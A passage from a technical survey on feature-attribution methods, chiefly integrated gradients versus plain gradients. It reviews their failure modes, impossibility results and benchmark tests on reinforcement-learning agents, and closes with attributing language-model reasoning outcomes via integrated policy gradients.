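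Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the flat stretch contributes. They split the path where the output first reached 90% of its total change. In the image classifier Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along, averaged over 2,500 photographs. The flat stretch after it produced only a tenth of the change in the output, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in total magnitude as those from the early stretch. The ratio was about 1.8 for two other classifiers. The full map was also more similar to the map from the flat stretch (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) than to the map from the early stretch (0.63).

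Split IG, the remedy Miglani and colleagues propose, keeps only the early part of the path. It needs few or no extra gradient evaluations, and the attributions still sum to 90% of the change in output. They tested it by removing pixels in order of rank, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measuring the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the early part, 0.249 for the full path (ordinary integrated gradients) and 0.157 for the flat part, so Split IG improved the ranking modestly.

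Opposing attributions on a flat stretch can be correct, as with the saw and the low ceiling whose effects on the jump logit cancel, and Split IG would discard them. Split IG also works poorly when the output overshoots. If a logit climbs from 0 to 3 and falls back to 1, it passes 0.9 early in the climb, and the method drops everything after that. Miglani and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before deciding whether to use it, which adds almost no computation.

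Plain saliency is hardly an improvement on integrated gradients. It uses a single gradient, so it can't accumulate noise along a path, but it takes that gradient at the end of the path, where the network's output is usually flat.

### Alternative paths

*Guided Integrated Gradients* traces much of the noise to pixels that have large gradients but little to do with the change in output. A pixel's attribution is its gradient multiplied by its change in value, summed along the path, so a pixel that changes while its gradient is small gets little attribution. At each step, the paper's algorithm changes only the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, among those that have not reached their final values. The pixels that matter most tend to change last, and because completeness still holds, most of the change in output is attributed to them.

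The table below gives some of the results with a black baseline. The score measures how well each map separates the regions that human annotators marked from the rest of the picture. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the retina scans, the maps are for a network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease.

| Method | Photographs (Inception) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
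| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Anchors are points where the path has to return to the straight line. Without them, Guided IG did worse than an edge detector on the retina scans, although it was the best of these methods on photographs. An edge detector does not use the network, yet on photographs it scored within 0.045 of integrated gradients, so the test measures little about the network.

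Guided IG has to run its steps one after another. It can also make the problem of unrealistic frames worse, because some pixels reach full brightness while their neighbours are still black. Anchors limit how far the path can move from the straight line.

Other methods change the path for different reasons. Blur IG, for example, avoids faded frames. *IG2* (2024) constructs both the baseline and the path from gradients to avoid flat regions. In its example, the output is max(x₁, x₂) and x₁ is larger all along the straight path, so x₂ gets no credit. The new path starts from (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. However, attributions measure the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so changing the baseline alone changes what they measure. *FRInGe* (2026) describes further variants, including some that follow adversarial changes to the input.

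Other methods keep the straight path but weight its points differently. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the region where the output changes quickly, because gradients there are more informative. Kamalov and colleagues propose path-sampled integrated gradients, which instead average over baselines placed along the path. This gives more weight to gradients near the input, where saturation is most likely. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0, input 2 and evenly spread baselines, x gets an attribution of 0.25 instead of 1. Kamalov and colleagues prove that the shortfall equals the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline, which is 0.75 here.

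Researchers therefore disagree about which part of the path to trust. The main comparisons used image classifiers, so there is little basis for choosing one of these paths for a policy without testing it on that policy.

### Interactions that disappear from the map

Integrated gradients divide the joint effect of several features among them, and the map does not show that the effect was joint. Consider three agents that see a key (x₁) and a door (x₂). The first moves forward only if both are present, the second adds up separate contributions from each, and the third moves forward if either is present. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), all three get the same attributions:

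| Agent | Output | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Output without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Adds them up | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ |
| Needs either | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Hiding the key would stop the first agent, weaken the second and have no effect on the third. The plain gradients happen to differ here, but they cannot identify interactions in general. For example, x₁ + x₂ also has the gradient (1, 1), but it has no interaction.

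Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, analysed this problem for Shapley values. A function can be split into parts that depend on one feature, parts that depend on two, and so on. The Shapley value divides each part equally among its features:

φᵢ = Σ_{S containing i} f_S / |S|,

where f_S is the part that depends on exactly the features in S and |S| is their number. Once these shares have been added up, nothing distinguishes features that work together from features that carry the same information. Enouen and Liu proved that Shapley values can answer every question about a set of possible functions only if those functions have no interactions. The proof does not cover integrated gradients, but for the three agents above the two methods give identical values.

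Enouen and Liu suggest checking for the problem by training a generalised additive model, which adds up separate functions of each feature, on the same data. If it matches the network's accuracy, interactions are probably unimportant and one number per feature is enough. The additive model might match the network on cart-pole, which has four named variables. It would almost certainly do worse than a policy that takes pixels as input, and Enouen and Liu found a large gap in accuracy when classifying photographs of birds.

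Another remedy is to report groups of features. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) searches for sets of features that interact and gives each set a joint score. On artificial functions with known interactions, it recovered most of them. For a policy, one can measure the interaction between two objects directly:

F(both) − F(without the first) − F(without the second) + F(without either).

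This equals 1, 0 and −1 for the three agents. The 12,288 CoinRun inputs form about 75 million pairs, but ten objects form only 45. Testing those 45 pairs takes 56 forward passes: one for the original frame, ten with one object removed and 45 with two removed. The number of passes grows quickly for larger groups, and the frames with objects painted out have to look realistic.

### Different maps for the same output

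Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how they are distributed, so a tiny change in the input can rearrange the map without affecting the output. For example, for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁ at the input (1, 0.99) and all of it to x₂ at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 in both cases. An agent that reacts to whichever of two enemies is closer could produce maps that flip like this from one frame to the next. Saliency maps based on plain gradients flip in the same way.

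Ghorbani and colleagues attack the map by searching for small input changes that disturb it as much as possible without changing the network's prediction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the classifier still recognised a windflower in a photograph after the attack, but only 0.1% of the 1,000 pixels that integrated gradients had ranked highest were still in the top 1,000.

Their reply is to train the network so that its attributions are stable. One version of their method minimises the average of

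ℓ(x) + λ max_{x*} Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x*)|,

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss, x* is any input within a small distance of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. IGᵢ(x, x*) is feature i's attribution for the change in loss between x and x*, with x as the baseline. The absolute values are essential. If λ is 1 and they are left out, the attributions sum to ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x) and the expression becomes the largest loss near x. Minimising that is standard adversarial training, which makes predictions stable but allows large attributions to cancel. After training with two versions of the new penalty, about 59% and 60% of the top 1,000 pixels in the windflower picture survived the attack.

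This takes a lot of computation, because every training update has to search for the worst x* and compute integrated gradients at each step of the search. With ten search steps and ten path points, each training example needs about 100 gradient evaluations instead of one, plus second derivatives to update the weights. The result is also a different network, so like the retrained driving policy described earlier, it can replace the original but can't be used to explain it.

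Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can in general be both robust to small input changes and sensitive to recourse, meaning that it points towards a change that would alter the decision. Suppose a policy brakes whenever x is at most −1 or at least 1, and someone can change x by up to 1. At x = −0.5, only lowering x will make the policy brake, and at x = 0.5 only raising it will. The attribution should be negative at the first point and positive at the second. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between them, and there it fails to indicate a change that would make the policy brake, even though one exists. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for several methods, including integrated gradients, and suggest allowing an explanation to contain more than one attribution.

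### Maps that survive a random network

If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output, and compared the maps at each stage (17 for Inception-v3). In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

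Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients fell between the two. Its signed attributions lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but their absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages.

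The outline survives because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the picture. If the average gradient at every pixel were randomly 1 or −1, a pixel of brightness 0.9 would get 0.9 or −0.9, and a black pixel would get 0. The absolute values would reproduce the picture exactly, although the gradients contained no information about it. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly clear for handwritten digits on a black background. Gradient × input has the same effect, but plain saliency does not because it doesn't multiply by the input.

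Guarding against this failure takes little extra computation. One can keep the signs and look at the average gradient that the calculation already produces before the multiplication. Running the test takes one more set of maps for each randomised copy of the policy. The CoinRun analysis would need particular care, because randomising only the layers above 2b would leave that layer's activations unchanged, so an inactive channel would still get zero everywhere.

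Later work weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which integrated gradients passed when the signs of the attributions were kept. It also proves that, under mild conditions, maps of independent random noise score close to the best possible on the image-similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. Plain gradients may therefore have done well partly because they are noisy.

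Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers discard a feature, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers compute, so an accurate map should still leave that feature dark after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients, despite failing the randomisation tests.

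Whether a method passes these tests also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that a randomised network computes a different function, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the new function caused a surprising map. The tests can still catch a map that mostly shows the input, but passing them does not establish that a map is accurate.

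### What completeness rules out

Completeness can make integrated gradients unsuitable for showing how the output responds to a small change in the input. Suppose three networks each output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2. The first rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The second stays at 0 until x = 1 and then rises. The third climbs to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every case. But raising x slightly above 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. The plain gradients at x = 2 are 0, 1 and −1, which match these changes.

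Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this to every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. They consider any rule that uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about how the network behaves near the input. For each rule, the lowest chance of a correct answer over all networks where the answer is yes and the lowest chance over all networks where it is no add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

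The result assumes that the set of possible networks is moderately rich, for example that it includes piecewise linear functions with enough pieces. It also requires the networks to be free to vary away from the neighbourhood in question. A network can then behave in any way near the input and compensate elsewhere, so that the attributions stay the same. The theorem covers questions such as:

- Does changing a feature by a limited amount change the output noticeably?
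- Would raising the feature give a higher output than lowering it?
- Does the feature have any effect at all near this input?

An engineer might ask these questions about a policy, for instance whether a robot would still brake if a sensor reading were slightly lower. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient can answer the first question if the change is small enough.

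Their remedy is to run the network on changed inputs and look at the outputs. In the example, one forward pass at x = 2.1 distinguishes all three networks. The number of passes grows with the size of the neighbourhood and the number of features that change together, but can still be lower than the number needed for integrated gradients.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients may still do better than guessing on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen many failures of attribution methods in practice, but those failures do not show how often a trained policy comes close to the worst case.

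Enouen and Liu object that the theorem sets too high a standard for a single attribution. For f = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), the Shapley value of x₁ is zero at x₁ = ¼, but only because the cosine is zero there. To study the neighbourhood, one would compute the attribution at several nearby inputs. In the example with three networks, integrated gradients at x = 2.1 are 1, 1.1 and 0.9, which distinguishes the networks. This is a fair defence of the method, but each new input requires gradients at another full set of path points, and the networks' outputs at x = 2.1 already show how they differ.

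Plain gradients also have an impossibility result, from *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls an explanation informative if the functions consistent with both the prediction and the explanation are less able to fit random labels than those consistent with the prediction alone. Knowing the gradient at one point hardly restricts a differentiable function elsewhere, so gradient explanations are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. They become informative if the function is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. A policy trained to be robust may come closer to meeting the first condition.

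*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can succeed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features so strongly correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, as might happen with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun. No ranking can then put every pair of features in order, reflect each model accurately and stay the same across models. The argument is a few lines long and has been checked by computer. Averaging attributions over many trained models gives a steadier ranking, but this is little help when investigating one particular agent, because the average describes what agents trained this way tend to use, and that agent may use something else.

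## Tests of attribution methods on reinforcement learning agents

Very few studies compare integrated gradients with plain saliency on policies, and the most detailed one, from 2026, found them equally faithful. Most tests of attribution on agents cover other methods, and several early ones relied on visual impressions. Another early study carefully tested the claims that people make about an agent after looking at its attribution maps.

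### From a map to a claim that can fail

Of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected in their 2019 survey, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. One was about Ms. Pac-Man, where saliency maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions in the maze. When the researchers placed an extra pellet next to its usual route, the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, the researchers turned a formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation.

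Other claims were impossible to test. One said that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, which results in {behaviour B}.

In Breakout, for example, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball destroy bricks from behind. The popular claim that agents aim at tunnels can be restated as an inference that, because the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. The researcher then changes the bricks in a way that should not affect the agent's ability to identify the tunnel or how it moves the paddle,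 and checks whether the saliency stays on the tunnel.

The change has to be one that the game itself could produce. Blurring a patch of the picture changes only the pixels. Teleporting the agent does change the game, but it may change several relevant things at once, which makes the result hard to interpret. Moving the whole wall sideways preserves the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues made such changes in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that gives access to every object's position, and measured each object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

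### Tunnels, scores and enemies

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) reports three case studies on agents trained with A2C to play Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. It covers plain gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps, which measure the effect of masking a whole object, but not integrated gradients.

In Breakout, the area around the tunnel was highly salient. The saliency faded when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general therefore failed. The maps could still be accurate, because an agent that has learned to exploit a tunnel only in certain places should produce different maps when the tunnel moves.

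In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its route. To test this, the researchers reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the score did matter, as the maps had suggested. But the saliency of the score stayed much the same even when the agent played badly, so a viewer could not have told from the maps which changes had harmed it. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object maps, and below 0.29 for plain gradients in the three cases reported.

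In the last case study, enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. For plain gradients, the correlations in ordinary play were weak but in the expected direction. After the enemies were moved, the slope was exactly zero for all five.

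This result refutes the pattern people thought they saw, but the agent may still avoid nearby enemies. Plain saliency could fail to show this because of saturation, if the logit for turning away levels off before an enemy gets close. Repeating the experiment with integrated gradients would help to show whether saturation is hiding the avoidance or the agent doesn't avoid nearby enemies at all.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are suitable for generating hypotheses about an agent but not for confirming them. Their evidence comes from one network design and two deterministic games. They also warned that repeated changes to the game would not work well for agents with memory.

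### Judging maps by eye

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained agents to control two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, and reach a red ball using 64 by 64 pixel camera images. Some agents also received measurements of the arm's joints, and some trained with randomised colours and textures, a common way to prepare robots for the real world.

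They compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures the change in output, and with Grad-CAM. For each action, Grad-CAM computes

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the activation map of channel k in a convolutional layer and wₖ is the average gradient of the action's score with respect to that channel. Dai and colleagues found Grad-CAM and integrated gradients only somewhat interpretable and thought that occlusion worked best. Integrated gradients produced visible artefacts with a black baseline and gave better maps with the average camera image. Occlusion needed a similar correction. Some agents seemed to mistake a blurred patch for the target, so the researchers filled the patch from the average image instead.

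They then put a red cube next to the ball and compared the occlusion maps with how often each agent reached the ball.

| Agent | Saliency on the cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, random visuals, camera and joints | Yes | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fetch, random visuals, camera only | No | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Jaco, fixed visuals, camera and joints | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
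| Jaco, fixed visuals, camera only | Large | 99.5% | 27.4% |

Only the first Fetch agent's map highlighted the cube, yet the cube affected that agent less than the second. The two Jaco agents had very different maps but failed about equally often. Part of the mismatch may arise because the maps show the best agent of each type, while the success rates are averages over several agents. Still, the method that looked best to the researchers was a poor guide to what would distract an agent.

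In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) examined agents that play Breakout and Seaquest. They found plain gradients too noisy for debugging and preferred guided backpropagation, which gave clear maps that stayed consistent from frame to frame. They did not test integrated gradients or score any of the maps numerically.

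The researchers' best evidence for the maps is that they helped find bugs. One Seaquest agent was scoring over 3,000 points, so its rewards did not indicate a problem, but the gradients in its value branch were strong and chaotic. This led the researchers to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the branches. The maps were less useful for explaining individual actions. Another agent responded strongly to the oxygen meter but had never learned to surface, and the objects Grad-CAM highlighted had no visible relationship to the action taken.

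Rosynski and colleagues also disputed Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector, reporting that its maps changed with how well an agent was trained. However, they compared agents at different stages of training and did not replace the weights with random ones, so their result does not contradict the randomisation tests. A map could change during training and still get much of its appearance from edges in the image.

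### Fidelity and stability scores

Numerical tests usually measure fidelity by removing features. According to the survey by Cheng and colleagues, researchers either remove the features that an explanation ranks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops, or remove the other features and check that it does not.

XRL-Bench, the 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, has four measures that change input features and record how the agent's output responds. Two replace features with zeros and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. The agent should rarely do so when important features are masked, and usually do so when unimportant ones are. The other two add a little random noise and record how much the output changes, which should be a lot for important features and little for unimportant ones. Each measure combines the results from changing different numbers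 of features.

The stability measure adapts Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio to relative changes. If e and e′ are the attribution maps for an input x and a slightly altered input x′, it is the largest value of

‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖

over many altered inputs, where the divisions inside the norms apply feature by feature. For example, if a 1% change in the input changes the attributions by 20%, the ratio is 20. Lower values are better, but a map that never changes gets a perfect score of 0 without explaining anything. Dividing by e also gives a lot of weight to features whose attributions are close to zero.

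The table shows results for Breakout, except for the last column, which shows instability on Pong. SARFA is the action-specific perturbation method that Puri and colleagues tested on chess players.

| Method | Same action, important masked (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant masked (higher is better) | Change from noise, important (higher is better) | Change from noise, unimportant (lower is better) | Instability | Instability, Pong |
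|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 1.748 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.044 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 1.755 | 0.384 | 0.659 | 5.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 1.812 | 0.364 | 0.109 | 0.758 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 1.225 | 0.991 | 0.653 | 2.291 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.258 | 0.387 | 1.370 | 0.621 | 0.649 | 3.570 |

On Breakout, integrated gradients were about six times as stable as perturbation saliency and beat it on three of the four fidelity measures. But they were the worst of the five methods at finding pixels whose removal changes the action. On Pong, DeepSHAP was about 17 times as stable as integrated gradients. The ranking changed again in the benchmark's basketball game, where integrated gradients were the second least stable of seven methods.

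The fidelity scoring gives integrated gradients a slight advantage. For methods that can give negative attributions, such as integrated gradients, Xiong and colleagues ranked features by signed value and by absolute value, then reported the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency give only positive values, so they had only one ranking to score.

The masking results for Pong seem to reveal little about attribution. After masking, the agent kept its original action in 11% to 17% of cases, whether the masked pixels were supposedly important or not. Choosing at random among Pong's six actions would match the original action 17% of the time. Setting pixels to zero apparently disrupts this agent regardless of which pixels are chosen.

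Xiong and colleagues suggest that integrating gradients makes the explanations smoother, but the benchmark does not include the plain gradients needed to test this. The results can show that integrated gradients are steadier than perturbation on some games, but not that averaging along a path is the reason.

A case from a commercial fighting game was more convincing than the scores. A bot kept repeating a basic attack when it should have followed up with a special skill. Xiong and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate the bot and computed Shapley values for the trees. These pointed to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The cause was a bug in the game's interface, which failed to register that the bot was on the ground after an attack. After the developers fixed the bug, the bot learned the combination.

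### When the test resembles the method

A masking score depends on what replaces the masked features. Suppose a policy's preference for jumping is 2x₁ + 3x₂, and both features equal 1. Replacing them with 0, one at a time, lowers the preference by 2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. If blurring instead changes x₁ to 0.2 and x₂ to 0.9, the drops are 1.6 and 0.3, and x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline will match the first ranking and a blur-based method will match the second, so each will fail the other test even though it correctly measures the effect of its own replacement values.

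The IJCAI 2025 conference paper *Why the Agent Made that Decision* shows how large this effect could be. Its method, VisionMask, trains a network to draw a mask for each action. During training, the agent sees frames that keep only the region the mask selects and fill the rest with a background value, and the network learns to draw masks that preserve the agent's choice of action. The paper's accuracy score measures how often the agent repeats its original action on frames made in the same way. On Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 95.9%, against 16.9% for the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues. On a highway driving task, the scores were 98.1% and 92.7%. Some of VisionMask's lead comes from being trained for what the score measures, since the perturbation method is not designed to find a region that is sufficient by itself.

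The paper also reports insertion and deletion scores, which track the probability of the chosen action as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. Changing the fill value from the background to black lowered VisionMask's insertion score on Super Mario Bros. from 67.5 to 51.7 (worse) and its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8 (better).

Stability scores can have the same problem. RISE, a method that tries many random masks, was by far the most stable of the six methods in the paper. The researchers attribute this to RISE using the same type of perturbation as the stability test. Its maps were also almost uniform, with a sparseness of at most 2% in all six environments, so they had little room to change. Participants in the paper's human study judged only VisionMask's maps. Over 89% found them helpful, but the study did not test whether the maps helped participants predict the agent's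 actions.

The noise-based measures in XRL-Bench would probably favour plain saliency. If each feature in a set K receives independent random noise of size σ, and σ is small, the expected change in the output is approximately

σ √(2/π) √(Σ_{i in K} gᵢ²),

where gᵢ is the plain gradient for feature i. The features that maximise this are those with the largest absolute gradients, which is exactly how plain saliency ranks them. A win for plain saliency on this measure would confirm that it predicts the effects of small changes, but would not show whether it had missed a saturated feature.

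### Integrated gradients against plain gradients

Recent comparisons often leave out integrated gradients, saliency maps or both. The VisionMask study includes neither, and Beylier and colleagues compared four methods in 2025 without integrated gradients. In one direct test, on the simple game described earlier, Xing and colleagues found only a modest improvement, using a score based on assumptions about which parts of the picture mattered.

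In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether attributions could reproduce the agent's action, which avoided assumptions about which objects deserve credit. For each object, such as a pellet in Pac-Man, they computed an attribution for every action and assigned the object to the action with the highest one. The reconstructed action was the most common assignment among objects within a certain distance of the agent, so if most nearby pellets were assigned to "west", the reconstructed action was west. The score was the proportion of frames in which the reconstructed action matched the agent's.

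Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout, using at least 6,000 frames of each. In most cases, occlusion reproduced the agent's actions better than plain saliency, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients with 50 steps. In one example frame, all three gradient methods assigned some pellets to moves that could not reach them. The researchers suspect unrealistic inputs impair the gradient methods, and that a baseline of zeros has no useful meaning in these games.

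In the version of Pac-Man where the input is a grid of zeros and ones, the all-zero baseline for integrated gradients is an empty grid, without even Pac-Man in it. Occlusion can remove a single pellet, which gives almost the same grid as the game would after Pac-Man had eaten it. Occlusion therefore had a more realistic comparison, though a better baseline might have given integrated gradients one too. The main result is a difference between occlusion and the gradient methods as a group, and it does not establish that integrating gradients helped.

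Chen and colleagues also got better reconstructions by attributing outputs after a softmax than by attributing the raw scores. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to avoid the softmax, but the voting may explain it. The derivative of an action's probability is proportional to that probability, so likely actions tend to get larger attributions, which can bias the vote towards the action the agent was already going to take.

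The most detailed comparison is Afifi's *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies policies that plan delivery routes by choosing the next customer, taking account of vehicle capacity, time windows and other constraints. Afifi applied plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to six types of policy, combining three network designs with two ways of handling constraints. All were tested on problems with 50 customers.

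To measure fidelity, Afifi perturbed the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the policy changed its next choice. With plain gradients, the choice changed in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the policy. The three methods' averages over the six policies differed by no more than two percentage points. By this measure, the extra gradient evaluations for integrated gradients had no clear benefit.

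For the policies with an attention-based design, however, the two methods ranked the kinds of information differently. Plain gradients assigned about 60% of the credit to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. For the two graph-based designs, both methods ranked geometry first.

The fidelity test cannot settle this disagreement, because perturbing a customer changes its location, demand and time window together. A better test would change one kind of information at a time, for example by widening every time window, and measure how often the policy's choice changed. Units may explain part of the disagreement. Converting demand from kilograms to tonnes changes the plain gradient for demand but leaves its integrated gradients attribution the same, because integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance.

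Afifi also checked how much the results depended on training. For the attention-based design, perturbing the customer that plain gradients ranked highest changed 47% of choices in trained policies and 27% in policies with random weights. For one of the graph-based designs, the difference was larger, at 49% against 12%. The customer ranked most important was the same across separately trained copies of a policy only about half the time, and integrated gradients were no more consistent than plain gradients.

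The advantage of integrated gradients is clearer for image classifiers. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks attribution methods on ten measures of faithfulness for each of three classifiers, with lower ranks being better. Integrated gradients had average ranks of 7.6, 7.0 and 5.4, compared with 11.0, 11.1 and 10.6 for plain saliency. The results for routing policies suggest this advantage may not hold for agents.

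A stronger test would need a system in which the correct attributions are known. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had added the important pixels themselves. It proposes using a differentiable version of the Atari console, a complex system whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can compare attributions with the actual computation. This could expose methods that give wrong answers. However, the console runs a program that people wrote, so a method that explains it correctly could still fail on a trained policy, whose response to unfamiliar inputs nobody designed.

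## Attributing the outcome of a long trajectory in language models

A language model that solves a maths problem makes hundreds of choices in a row, and people usually want to know why its final answer was right or wrong. Explaining one choice at a time, as with a jump or the next delivery stop, does not show why the whole sequence led to that answer.

The model is a policy in the same sense as a game-playing agent. The state s_t is the problem plus everything written so far, the action a_t is the next token, and a softmax over the vocabulary gives the probability of each token. The environment only appends the chosen token to the text. At the end, a checker compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

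Suppose a solution has 550 tokens, and each has a 0.1% chance of being an error that makes the final answer wrong. The model then succeeds 58% of the time. A component that doubles the chance of an error to 0.2% hardly affects any single token, but it lowers the success rate to 33%. Attributing the final answer wouldn't reveal the component's effect either. If the model miscalculated 25% of 80 early on and reasoned correctly from there, the attribution would highlight the miscalculated number in the text, not whatever made the model write it.

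### Differentiating a reward that has no derivative

Backpropagation cannot carry the reward back through the solution, because the model samples discrete tokens and the checker gives only a verdict. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li and colleagues get around this with Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), which borrows an identity from reinforcement learning:

∂/∂h E[R(τ)] = E[ R(τ) × ∂ log π(τ)/∂h ].

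Here τ is a complete solution, R(τ) is its reward and π(τ) is its probability. The identity holds because the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so there is no need to differentiate it. Training algorithms use the identity with h as the network's weights, whereas IPG keeps the weights fixed and uses internal activations as h.

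For example, suppose the answer is a single token, and an activation h is the log-odds of the correct token over a wrong one. The expected reward is p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), whose derivative is p(1 − p). The identity gives the same result by multiplying the probability p that the model writes the correct token, the reward of 1, and the derivative of log p, which is 1 − p.

For longer answers, log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, so the gradient has one term per token. To reduce noise, Li and colleagues replace the reward with an advantage, which compares several solutions to the same problem:

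A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of five solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.2 and each incorrect one about −0.8. If all five get the same reward, the problem contributes nothing.

The last step is to integrate along a path from a baseline h′, here all zeros, to the actual activations. Component i gets the attribution

IPGᵢ = Σ_t (h_{t,i} − h′_{t,i}) × ∫₀¹ E[ A_t × ∂ log π(a_t | s_t; h′_t + α(h_t − h′_t)) / ∂h_{t,i} ] dα.

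The sum runs over the tokens of the solution. The term in front of the integral is the difference between the component's activation at token t and the baseline. Inside the integral, the derivative measures how strongly the component pushed towards the token the model wrote. A_t counts that push in the component's favour if the solution was better than average and against it if it was worse.

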